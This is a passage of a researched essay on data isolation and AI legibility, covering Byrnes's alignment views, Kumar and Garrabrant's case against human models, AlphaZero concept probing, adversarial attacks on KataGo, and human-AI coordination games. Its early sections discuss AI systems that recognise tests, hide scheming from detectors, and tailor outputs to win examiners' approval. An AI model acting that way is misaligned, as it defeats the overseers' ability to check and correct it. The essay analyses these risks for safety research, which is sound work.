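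Byrnes disagrees that pretence is hard. People easily keep track of both a television drama and the actors in it, and he thinks lying tires us for emotional reasons that a sociopath would not share. A capable system might also recognise the invented situations as tests. If developers examined its internals and found scheming, retraining it in the same way would produce the same result, and training it against the detector would teach it to hide its thoughts. He also thinks the comparison with evolution fails, because evolution selected the human reward function over many generations, whereas AI developers normally write the reward function themselves. They could not afford to repeat a large training run millions of times to search for a better reward function.

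This last reply is persuasive against the idea that kindness will emerge by itself, but less so against attempts to design a reward that produces it, which is what Byrnes works on. He believes a solution probably exists, since people are both capable and often kind, though he allows that kindness may require growing up with a human body in a human community. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* discusses three ways copying human instincts might fail: the AI might care about the wrong beings, its honesty and helpfulness might have depended on a balance of power that no longer held, or its desire for particular outcomes might eventually crowd out its virtues.

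When asked what would count against his view, Byrnes said he would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, trained a system from random settings by reinforcement learning, and got something that wasn't ruthless. He said he would probably also be confused if heavy reinforcement learning left a model's chain of thought unrecognisable in any language and the model still behaved well. The first test closely resembles what Ineffable Intelligence says it is planning. But that test would be informative only if the system knew enough about people to have an opportunity to mistreat them.

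### The case for avoiding human models

Byrnes worries about systems that understand people without caring about them. Another response is to keep AI systems from understanding people. Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued for this in a 2019 essay, *Thoughts on Human Models*. They use "human model" for anything in an AI system that represents what people prefer or how they think and behave. Their proposal is a form of knowledge isolation, and it usually requires data isolation too.

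Supporters of isolation worry mainly about losing independent checks. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and people examine the design before building it. They want a good design, but they can only test whether it looks good to them. A system without a model of humans has had to work on the transit problem itself, so a convincing design is decent evidence that the trains will run well. If the system can also predict what will convince its examiners, the design may look good for that reason instead. In technical terms, the system's outputs have more mutual information with the process meant to check them.

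Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam with past papers, which makes a high score weaker evidence of how well the student knows the subject. Some of the problem remains even when the system has no information about people, because developers will reject designs that look wrong and adjust the system until they see one they like. Over many rounds, they could end up selecting designs that look right to them but aren't. However, developers go through far fewer rounds of selection than a system does when it optimizes against its own model of their approval, so Kumar and Garrabrant expect the resulting bias to be weaker.

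Some proponents of isolation also worry about programming errors. If a mistake makes a system pursue some goal without limit, they would rather the goal concern abstract puzzles than human preferences, because a system that has learned what people value could pursue the opposite after an accidental change of sign. OpenAI reported a mild case in 2019 while training GPT-2 on human ratings. A bug reversed both the reward and the KL penalty, and the model learned to write fluent text that was as sexually explicit as possible, because the raters had been told to give such text very low scores. If the model had learned nothing about the raters' preferences, the bug could not have made it pursue their opposite so specifically.

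Knowledge of people would also help a system manipulate its overseers. And if a system cares about human welfare, a hostile party could threaten people to influence it. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that the worst outcomes are more likely when a system models humans, though one that doesn't could still cause a catastrophe.

Two further reasons are more speculative. A detailed enough model of a person might be conscious, in which case the system could harm it. A system that predicts goal-directed people might also develop parts that pursue goals of their own, although Kumar and Garrabrant think this adds only a little to the risk.

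If these arguments are right, isolation could make a system easier to oversee. People with imperfect tools for examining a model's internals might be able to tell whether it was reasoning about proteins or people. If the model had a legitimate reason to reason about people, it would be much harder to tell whether that reasoning was aimed at helping or manipulating them.

Human oversight teaches a system about humans. An automatic check that a proof is valid reveals little about human psychology, but a person's comments on how the system reasoned reveal much more, and training on them encourages the system to model that person. Developers who want to keep a system from modeling humans may therefore have to accept feedback isolation, and with it a greater risk that the system learns a bad way of reasoning because nobody corrected it. How much a system learns about people also depends on its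 task. A system for marketing would have to learn about them however it received its feedback, whereas a system for physics might learn little about them even with some human supervision.

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge several of these difficulties. Transit is for people, so even describing a transit problem gives the system information about them, and a collection of puzzles reflects the interests of whoever wrote it. It is also hard to specify what we want without letting the system learn it from us. They suggest that a system trained in a computer-generated world would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. But someone would then have to apply its abilities to useful work without telling it much about the people it was working for. They don't consider their case decisive, but they think it is a reason to do more research.

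Their argument applies poorly to an agent that starts without human data and then works among people. Such an agent would learn to model people from its own experience. It would then have the knowledge that Kumar and Garrabrant fear, without the habits of human behaviour that Byrnes credits to imitation.

### Shared concepts and separate goals

Isolation would make an AI's values less difficult to understand if every capable system developed roughly the same concepts as people. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed something like this in his natural abstraction hypothesis. A litre of gas contains more than 10²² molecules, but a short summary, such as its temperature and pressure, captures almost everything about it that matters at a distance. Wentworth conjectures that most of the physical world can be summarised this way, that many different kinds of mind would learn roughly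 the same summaries, and that these match everyday human concepts.

Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a related claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), suggesting that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of the world behind the data. They gave pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, then compared which items each model represented as similar. More capable language models agreed better with the vision models. But the highest agreement was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

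Later evidence on this is mixed. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues translated one text model's internal representations into another's without using any matched examples. This would be very difficult if the two had little structure in common. But in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that common similarity measures rise with network size even when the networks' representations aren't really similar. After they corrected for this, models still tended to place the same items close together, but most of the evidence for a shared overall structure disappeared.

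None of these comparisons tests data isolation, because the language models learned from human writing and the vision models learned mostly from pictures that people chose to take. The models may agree because their data represents the world accurately, or because people shaped the data in similar ways. Researchers have also found human concepts inside AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught successor to AlphaGo Zero. That finding is more relevant, although chess is a very small domain whose rules people invented.

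Even agents that agreed completely about concepts could have different goals. Two chess programs could have the same understanding of the game, with one trained to win and the other to lose. Both would need to know when a king is in danger, but they would use that knowledge for opposite purposes. Similarly, a doctor and a poisoner can share an exact concept of a lethal dose. Agents can converge on the same model of the world without agreeing on which of the states it represents are worth bringing about, as Byrnes's example of the observer in the ice-cream queue also shows.

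Shared concepts would still be useful. If an isolated system had a recognisable concept of human suffering, researchers might be able to find it, check what part it played in the system's plans, and perhaps even build a goal around it. But two concepts that match on ordinary cases can differ on extreme ones, and a capable optimizer looks for extremes. Byrnes's FAQ on reinforcement learning and search gives the example of an image classifier. Searching for the picture that most strongly triggers one of its categories produces bizarre patterns, even if the classifier labels everyday photographs correctly. Testing whether two models group ordinary photographs the same way would not detect this problem.

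Convergence would also make knowledge isolation harder to maintain, because a system that reliably discovered the structure behind its data would be better at inferring that people exist. Its goals would still determine how it used that knowledge.

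## Games learned with and without human examples

Board games offer the cleanest test of data isolation because researchers can compare programs that learned the same game with and without human records. DeepMind made this comparison with AlphaGo Zero. Researchers have since studied the internal workings of its successor, AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself.

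### AlphaGo Zero and a network that copied people

AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes in a board position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program searches ahead by running 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. This search usually finds better moves than the network does alone. Training adjusts the network to match the search results and to predict the winners of the program's own games, which makes the next round of search stronger.

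To find out what human examples would contribute, the DeepMind team trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in a collection of amateur games. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, they tested the networks on professional games, measuring how often each network's top choice was the move the professional played and the error in its prediction of the winner.

| Network | Top choice matched the professional's move | Error in predicting the winner |
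|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play for 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play for 40 days, larger network | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The human-trained network was better at predicting moves, but the self-taught networks were better at predicting winners. (One sentence in the manuscript gives the opposite result for winners, which contradicts the data table.) The self-taught player was also much stronger, beating the human-trained one within 24 hours of starting to train.

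The team took this as a sign that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play". But the difference in accuracy is only three to five percentage points. Agreement is symmetric, so someone who used the professional's move to guess the self-taught network's top choice would also have been right about half the time, on a board with 361 points. The network that trained for longer agreed with professionals slightly more often, so these results don't show that extra self-play took it further from human play, though it was also larger.

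These figures probably overstate how familiar AlphaGo Zero's play would look in a real game. The test positions all came from human games, and the program's own games may lead to positions that people rarely reach. The test also used the network's output before any search, whereas in a game the program chooses its move after searching.

The match results are more dramatic but harder to interpret. After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. But DeepMind had also redesigned the network, and found that two of the changes were each worth about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison. It used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, and it had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. The larger version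 of AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11. Human data therefore gave Master no lasting advantage in strength, although Master also kept some hand-designed features that might have weakened it.

The table of move predictions leaves out Master, which started from human examples and then became far better than any human. Its score would have helped show whether a program that starts this way still plays in a human style after long self-play.

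AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people know about Go. After three hours of training, it captured stones greedily, like a beginner. By 19 hours, its games showed the fundamentals of territory, influence, and life and death (whether a group of stones can survive). It found five corner sequences common in professional play. At 47 hours, the corner sequence it played most often was another that professionals use, but it later switched to a variation that people had not known.

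AlphaGo Zero also learned things in a different order from people. Human beginners learn almost immediately about ladders, which are chases that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later in training. Observers who inferred from its sophisticated openings that it knew the basics, as they would with a human player, would have been wrong.

### Looking for human concepts inside AlphaZero

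Two players can choose the same move for different reasons, so matching moves are little evidence of legibility. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) examined the chess network with linear probes, which test whether a simple formula can recover a human concept from a network's internal activity.

When AlphaZero processes a position, each layer in the main part of its network produces 16,384 numbers. A chess concept can also be a number that a computer calculates from the position. It might be 1 if a player has both bishops and 0 otherwise, or a score for how freely the pieces can move. For a concept of the second kind, the probe is

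g(z) = w·z + b

where z is the layer's list of numbers, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The researchers chose w and b to match the concept as closely as possible on 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. They left AlphaZero itself unchanged. Then they tested the probe on 30,000 other positions. Its score, r², is 1 if the probe is always right and 0 if it does no better than guessing the average every time.

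The probe is deliberately limited to weighting and adding its inputs, so it can't compute a complicated concept on its own. If it can detect a concept from AlphaZero's activity but not from the raw board or an untrained network's activity, then training has made that concept easy to read from AlphaZero's activity.

McGrath and colleagues probed the network for 116 concepts of their own and for the components of the evaluation used by Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and could recover many of them at least in part. The preprint of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) reports when the concepts appeared during the million steps of training. Stockfish's overall score was very hard to recover for the first 16,000 steps, but by step 64,000 the probes reached an r² above 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards. Many other concepts began to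 emerge around step 32,000. The network also represented whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, so it does some looking ahead before the search begins.

The preprint also reports that the network's evaluation of positions began to depend on material (the value of the pieces on the board) at about step 16,000, and on king safety and mobility from about step 32,000. The relative values of the pieces settled close to those in chess textbooks. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, looked at games between versions from different stages of training before he saw these results. He noticed that the 16,000-step version had a crude understanding of material and that the 32,000-step version had a solid one. So a human expert could tell from its games what a self-taught system had learned, at least early in its training.

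Some of the probes' mistakes were informative. The researchers examined the positions where a probe's estimate differed most from Stockfish's overall score. In all 12 cases where the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's score doesn't need to account for this, because a separate part of the program follows exchanges to their end.

But the match with human concepts was incomplete. Probes did poorly on several concepts involving pawns. Stockfish's score for threats became easier to recover as AlphaZero improved, then harder as it improved further. AlphaZero may have come to evaluate threats differently from Stockfish, or stored the same information in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Either would be a problem for people who hoped that a system legible early in training would stay legible.

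Probes also detect only correlations, so a successful probe may be picking up something that usually accompanies the concept, and it doesn't show that the network uses the concept to choose moves. The positions came from human games, where human concepts are most likely to apply. The researchers compared AlphaZero with an untrained network, the raw board and random labels, but not with a network trained on human games. They showed that data isolation does not prevent a network from developing human concepts, but we can't tell from their experiment whether isolation makes those concepts rarer.

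AlphaZero's choice of openings is hard to predict for a different reason. The researchers trained it four times with different random starting settings and looked at its reply to the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. Two runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave a different reply nearly as high a probability. Chess theory regards the two replies as about equally good, so even someone who fully knew the rules, the reward and the training method could not have predicted which one a given run would favor.

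### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Probes can only find concepts that people already have. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that are absent from human play and then tried to teach them to people.

They began with AlphaZero's search, which compares a preferred line of play with inferior ones. Something in the network's activity should distinguish the two, so they looked for a list of weights v such that

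v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the network's activity along the preferred line and z⁻ is its activity along an inferior one. (If the plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.) They kept v as simple as possible, so that it would be more likely to capture a single idea. To avoid elementary ideas, they used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move.

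This produced many candidates, some of which were familiar ideas or applied to only one position. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in the preprint of *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, describe two filters. The first required that a concept be teachable to another AI. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on examples, and tested it on new positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

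The second filter was for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. In the last layer of the main network, AlphaZero's games produced about 5% more independent patterns of activity than human games did. The researchers treat this as a rough sign that AlphaZero's games contain something extra, though it doesn't show how many new ideas they contain.

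Four grandmasters, including Kramnik and Dommaraju Gukesh, then took part in a three-stage study. They attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42%, and 38% to 44%. Each player attempted only 12 or 16 puzzles per stage, and the smallest gain was one puzzle. Together, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's solutions and 24 of 52 afterward.

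This evidence is encouraging but weak. All four players received the lesson, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from easier puzzles in the last stage. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty may have varied. They also counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. In the last stage, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, which could mean they recognised the idea but didn't trust it.

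The players' comments show more clearly how strange the ideas were. In one position, most strong players would continue an attack on the black king, but AlphaZero moved its queen away to regroup on the other side of the board, which was the only way to keep its advantage. In another, it provoked a small weakness in Black's pawns that would later justify giving up its queen. One grandmaster called part of a plan "not natural" but could explain why it worked after seeing the moves. AlphaZero's ideas mostly combined familiar elements in unusual ways, giving less weight to material and more to space and active pieces.

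Schut and colleagues suspect that some of this strangeness comes from AlphaZero's objective, as well as from its lack of human examples. People play fallible opponents under time pressure, so they simplify when they are winning and complicate drawn positions in the hope of a mistake. AlphaZero plays as if its opponent were as good as it is, and its objective doesn't reward winning quickly. A program that learned from human games but was trained towards the same objective might play strangely in some of the same ways.

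The study shows that people can learn at least some of what an isolated system discovers. But the researchers selected ideas that were teachable, then taught them to some of the world's best players. We therefore can't infer from this result what fraction of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, or how much of it an ordinary supervisor would understand.

### Maia and the prediction of human mistakes

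AlphaGo Zero matched professionals' moves nearly as often as the human-trained network did, but professionals often find the best move, so a strong program can match many of their moves just by playing well. Weaker players' moves are a better test of whether a program resembles people, because predicting them also requires predicting mistakes.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen, Kleinberg and Anderson, 2020) presents Maia, a version of AlphaZero trained on human chess games, according to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*. Maia predicted people's moves much more accurately than existing chess engines, which predicted them poorly. It could also target a particular skill level, and the researchers extended their methods to predict when someone was about to blunder.

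Maia is similar in design to AlphaZero, which suggests that a program's predictability depends less on its design than on what it learns from. A network trained on club players' games has to learn which mistakes they make, while one trained to win does not, so people should find the first network's moves easier to anticipate.

But Maia's play is familiar partly because it is weak. Maia imitates people of limited skill, whereas an engine that makes better moves than any person must sometimes play differently from them. Comparing Maia with a champion program therefore doesn't isolate the effect of human data, because the two also differ in strength. Maia also illustrates the worry that human data teaches a system about its overseers, since the patterns that let it predict a blunder would help an opponent who wanted to cause one.

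### Superhuman programs that lose to bad play

The self-taught programs discussed so far were hard to predict move by move, but they seemed sure to win. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that expectations of victory could be wrong too. They trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a leading Go program that learned through self-play. This adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

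It did this without being good at Go, by luring KataGo into serious blunders with play that a competent opponent would ordinarily punish. The same attack worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it to beat such programs consistently without a computer's help. Yudkowsky had to allow for this possibility after AlphaGo lost its fourth game to Lee.

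Defences have had limited success. Wang and colleagues found that the underlying weakness persisted in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three further defences. One defended program withstood the original attack, but after more training, which took 8% as much computing power as the defence, the adversary won again with a slight variation on its old strategy.

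Self-play is an obvious possible cause of weaknesses in game-playing programs. A program that trains against copies of itself mostly encounters positions that those copies create. If the copies never play in some peculiar and apparently bad way, the program gets little practice responding to it. Its win rate against itself won't reveal the weakness, because both sides have it.

However, adding human games wouldn't necessarily close the gap, since people don't normally play that way either. The version of AlphaGo that lost a game to Lee had first learned from human games and still had a weakness he could find. Image classifiers and language models also learn from human data, and people routinely fool both with inputs designed to do so. The type of network could also be responsible for some of the mistakes. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* tested this with one of its three defences, which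 used a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, a design that builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods.

The attack works on several programs, so the weakness isn't peculiar to KataGo, but the programs may share it for any of these reasons. A better test would take two equally strong programs of the same design, one first trained on human games and one not, and put the same effort into attacking each. The Go attacks are good evidence that superhuman skill can hide severe weaknesses, but until someone reports a clear result from such a test, they do little to show that data isolation causes those weaknesses.

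### Beyond fixed rules and exact rewards

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but it needed a perfect copy of the rules to simulate the result of every move it considered and to score finished games. Its designers also matched the network to the grid of the board and built in the assumption that rotated positions are equivalent. They said their method applied most directly to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both players can see everything. A system that gives medical advice or runs a company has neither an exact reward nor a comparably accurate simulator.

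Chess is a favorable case for finding legible concepts in a system trained without human examples. The rules make some ideas useful to almost any strong player, so a program that didn't learn that queens are valuable would lose. Researchers could also draw on centuries of chess theory, and engine designers had already turned much of it into formulas that researchers could probe for. In a field that people understand less well, an isolated system might still develop concepts like ours, but it would be much harder to check whether it had.

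People could also test AlphaZero's strangest plans by playing them out. A grandmaster who doubts a queen sacrifice can follow the moves to the end and see who is winning. But an AI's unfamiliar plan for an economy might take years to produce results, and people might then disagree about whether the results were good. They would have to either reject plans they didn't understand, including good ones, or accept them on trust.

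The vulnerability to unusual opponents is more likely to carry over to other settings. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* argues that it should be especially easy to build a robust program for Go, because the best programs are far better than people on average, and in a contest with a single winner, playing well does not fundamentally conflict with resisting attack. If developers struggle with Go, they should expect at least as much trouble in settings where the goal is vague and nobody can list the possible moves.

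These games can reveal little about a system's values, because AlphaZero's goal is to win and there is nobody on the board it could help or mistreat. AlphaZero also assumes that the other player is as skilled as it is. This usually does no harm against an opponent, since a weaker one is generally easier to beat, but it could do great harm with a human partner.

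## What happens when agents trained without people must work with them

When two players cooperate, one player's mistakes hurt them both, and even two good players can still do badly if they misunderstand each other. To study this, researchers have trained agents on cooperative games without human data, using an automatic reward, and then paired them with people the agents had never encountered.

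### Why copies make poor practice partners

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. Let u(p, q) be the first player's expected payoff when she plays strategy p and her opponent plays q. She then has a strategy p* for which

u(p*, q) ≥ v for every q

where v is the most she can guarantee herself. An agent that finds p* needs no knowledge of its opponent, and self-play finds such a strategy if it converges. KataGo's defeats showed that a very strong program can still fall short of p*, but self-play at least has the right target.

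A cooperative game offers no such guarantee. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with two small games. In the competitive game, an agent that plans for a perfect opponent chooses the option that guarantees it 3 points, and it gets 7 when the human errs. In the cooperative game, the agent expects a perfect partner and chooses the option that would then earn 8 points, but it gets only 1 when the human errs.

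Even perfect players can fail together if their conventions differ. A convention is an arbitrary way of doing things that works only if partners share it, such as driving on the left. Copies of an agent always share conventions, so a high self-play score is no evidence that the agent could work with a stranger.

### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reduces the problem to a game with ten levers. Two strangers each choose a lever without communicating, and they get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

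An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine levers that pay 1, and it earns 1 when paired with its own copy. Nothing makes a separate training run settle on the same lever, so agents from two different runs match about one time in nine, for an expected payoff of 0.11. They would earn 0.9 every time if both chose the odd lever, but self-play steers agents away from it because it pays slightly less with a copy.

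Hu and colleagues' solution, other-play, still trains an agent with copies of itself, but randomly shuffles the labels that each copy sees. Training maximizes

E_φ[J(π¹, φ(π²))]

where π¹ and π² are the two players' strategies, J is their expected score, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules and payoffs unchanged. Relabelling can turn any of the nine levers into any other, so choosing one of them earns 1/9 on average. It can't disguise the odd lever, so the agent learns to choose that one.

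People often solve such problems with a focal point, an option that stands out because of what they both know. Two friends who lose each other in New York might both go to a famous landmark. Agents trained in data isolation lack this shared background. Other-play partly makes up for this by making them rely on the structure of the game.

However, the designers must tell the algorithm which labels it can swap. Other-play can also leave ties between incompatible strategies, as Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) showed in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Suppose two players choose between two identical levers in each of two rounds, and they happen to match in the first. They could both repeat their choice or both switch. Either plan works perfectly if both players follow it, however the levers are labelled, but a player who repeats will not match a partner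 who switches. Treutlein and colleagues added a tie-breaking rule that solves the formal problem, but pointed out that this research was trying to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

### Private codes in Hanabi

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players can see their partner's cards but not their own. They try to build five coloured piles in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use a hint token to point out all of the partner's cards of one colour or number. Three wrongly played cards end the game. Hint tokens are scarce, so players benefit from conventions that give each hint extra meaning.

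Self-play agents invent conventions of their own. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports that agents from separate training runs scored barely above zero together. Hu and colleagues found a pair in which one agent used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while the other took it to mean "play your second card". They compared three kinds of training:

| Training | Score with itself | Score with separately trained agents of the same kind | Score with people |
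|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | Not tested |
| Self-play, plus practice at judging which cards are playable | 23.99 | 20.99 | 9.15 |
| The same, with other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 | 15.75 |

(The agents in the second row differed only in their random starting settings, while those in the other rows also differed in network design.)

All three kinds of agent scored almost perfectly when paired with themselves, so that score barely helps predict how they would do with a stranger. The agents in the second row also did well with each other but badly with people. Separately trained AI systems can evidently arrive at compatible ways of playing that people don't share, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring human-like behaviour from agreement between AI systems.

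The human scores come from 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with each agent. Other-play did better in 15 of the 20 same-deck comparisons and tied in two. But 45% of its games ended early after three wrongly played cards, compared with 85% for self-play. Pairs of people on a popular Hanabi website average 17 points, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021), though they may have been more practised than the club members.

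Private codes can also make an agent harder to control. If an agent interprets a hint as an instruction to play a card when its partner meant the opposite, the partner can't use hints to correct it, and the result for the partner is much the same as if the agent were resisting correction.

### Overcooked with a model of human play

Carroll and colleagues tested whether human data would help agents work with people, using a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it for a shared reward. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained a network to imitate the players. They then used reinforcement learning to train an agent with this imitator as its partner.

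Sixty people recruited online each played with one kind of agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher than one trained by self-play, and higher than one from a population of three agents that had trained together. It did better than both in three kitchens and about as well as the better one in the other two.

This result depends partly on which games are counted. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games in which the recording was broken or the person wasn't cooperating, often because they were getting in the agent's way to see what it would do. With those games included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

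The agents' behaviour helps explain the scores. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot and would wait there for its human partner to deliver a soup while the partner was filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it acted as if traffic would go in only one direction and kept colliding with people until they gave way. The agent trained with the human model used both pots and sometimes followed the person's lead.

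People learned to work around the self-play agents, and Carroll and colleagues suspect this is why the gap was smaller than in simulations. An inflexible agent can be quite predictable once its partner knows its habits, but the partner has to do all the adapting.

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their result. The imitator was more erratic than a self-play partner, so training with it may have prepared the agent for more situations, regardless of how humanlike the imitator was. They thought this unlikely because training in a population hadn't helped. But a population of three agents that learn together may not vary much, since they can all settle on the same conventions.

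### Varied partners without human data

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) tried a much more varied population. Using a method called fictitious co-play, they first trained 32 agents separately by self-play, so that the agents could arrive at different conventions. They saved three versions of each agent: one from the start of training, one that earned about half the final reward, and the finished agent. They then froze all 96 versions and trained a new agent to score as well as possible with each of them. Because the frozen partners could no longer learn, the new agent had to adapt to them.

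The researchers recruited 114 people online, and each played 20 one-minute games with agents trained by different methods. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent served significantly more soups than teams with any other agent, including one trained with a model of human play, as in Carroll's study. People also preferred the fictitious co-play agent to every alternative, though the preference over the agent trained with the human model was only just significant (p = 0.047). The fictitious co-play agent used the two pots almost equally, as people did, and moved more than the other agents in most kitchens, which suggests fewer collisions.

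Variation in the training partners' skill mattered most. In tests with a stand-in that imitated human players, the agent and its partner served 10.6 soups per game. When the researchers trained an agent only with the 32 fully trained partners, the figure dropped to 4.7. With partners from just four training runs, but at all three skill levels, it was 8.4. An agent that has practised only with experts is apparently unprepared for a partner who stands still or wanders about, as people do.

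This is the strongest evidence that an agent can work well with people without learning from human examples. But the agent was compared with a fairly weak human model, trained on half of a set of five recorded games per kitchen, and a better model might have outperformed it. Strouse and colleagues also used their stand-in for human players to choose the size of the population, so a little human data influenced the design even though the agent never trained on it.

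The training partners differed in skill and habits, but they had also all learned to maximize the same score. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a person prefers to make tomato soup in a kitchen that has both tomatoes and onions, but the fictitious co-play agent adds onions to the person's tomatoes, producing a worthless mixture. The paper proposes training with partners that have different preferences, even ones that lower the score, but designers then have to think of the preferences that people might have.

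Another approach is to deliberately give the partners different conventions instead of leaving the differences to chance. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested an agent trained this way and three other agents with 25 people. In the ring-shaped kitchen, only the agent trained with diverse conventions beat the average score people achieved with an expert human partner. The result is impressive for an agent trained without human examples, but it comes from one kitchen and a small sample (p = 0.045).

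### When people dislike a partner that scores well

People can score well with a partner they don't understand or trust. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021), 29 people played three games with an other-play agent and three with SmartBot, a program whose handwritten rules include common human conventions. The participants didn't know which was which.

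Scores with the other-play agent and SmartBot did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but participants clearly preferred SmartBot. They said they trusted it more, understood it better and found it more reliable. One person totalled 70 points over three games with the other-play agent and 35 with SmartBot, yet strongly preferred SmartBot. Experienced players disliked the other-play agent most, perhaps because their knowledge of normal play did little to help them interpret it. More experienced players tended to score higher with SmartBot, but experience did not correlate significantly with score for the other-play agent.

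This comparison can't isolate the effect of human data, because SmartBot, unlike the other-play agent, is handwritten and also uses human conventions. A larger study by the same group, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), analysed games by 241 people, each of whom played with two of eight agents. It combined their answers about teamwork, trust, predictability and mutual understanding into a single rating.

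Some of the highest ratings went to agents trained by off-belief learning, which uses no human examples, so people do not always prefer a handwritten partner to a self-taught one. Agents at the first level of training learn to act only on what the game itself reveals, without reading hidden meaning into their partner's choices. Agents at the second level assume that their partner plays like a first-level agent, and so on. A person who knows the rules can therefore work out much of what the agent means without learning a private code.

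This time, participants rated SmartBot and the other-play agent similarly. The researchers describe this as consistent with their 2021 result, but participants in that study clearly preferred SmartBot. Most of those earlier participants were experienced players, which may explain some of the difference.

The team's score correlated only weakly with the rating (r = 0.20, excluding an agent that moved at random). People reacted strongly to moves that looked plainly wrong. They could press a button to mark a move as questionable, and when they did so after an agent played a card, 43% of the presses were for cards that the agent had enough information to identify as unplayable.

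Siu and colleagues suggest either training agents to avoid moves that look irrational or explaining such moves to people beforehand. The first approach could make agents easier to work with, but it could also rule out good moves that people don't understand at first, such as AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol. It would also reward agents for looking sensible, a problem similar to the one Kumar and Garrabrant saw in systems that can predict what their examiners will approve.

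### Cooperation among rivals in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory in Europe. The game has no element of chance, and players usually need help from rivals who may betray them. Researchers have mostly used the "no-press" version, in which players can't talk and have to infer each other's intentions from their moves. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained an agent on more than 150,000 human games, then improved it through self-play. The agent beat the popular rule-based programs.

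In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu, Lerer and Brown trained a Diplomacy agent without human games. It became superhuman at a two-player, zero-sum version. When they extended the method to the full game, the agent's strategy was incompatible with those of agents that had started from human data. They took this as evidence that Diplomacy has more than one equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. If so, an agent can play one equilibrium very well and still do badly among players who follow another.

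Similar training succeeded in the version where the agent had only an opponent and ran into trouble in the version where it also needed allies, which fits the theory well. But the full game is also much larger, so the need for allies was not the only difference between the two versions.

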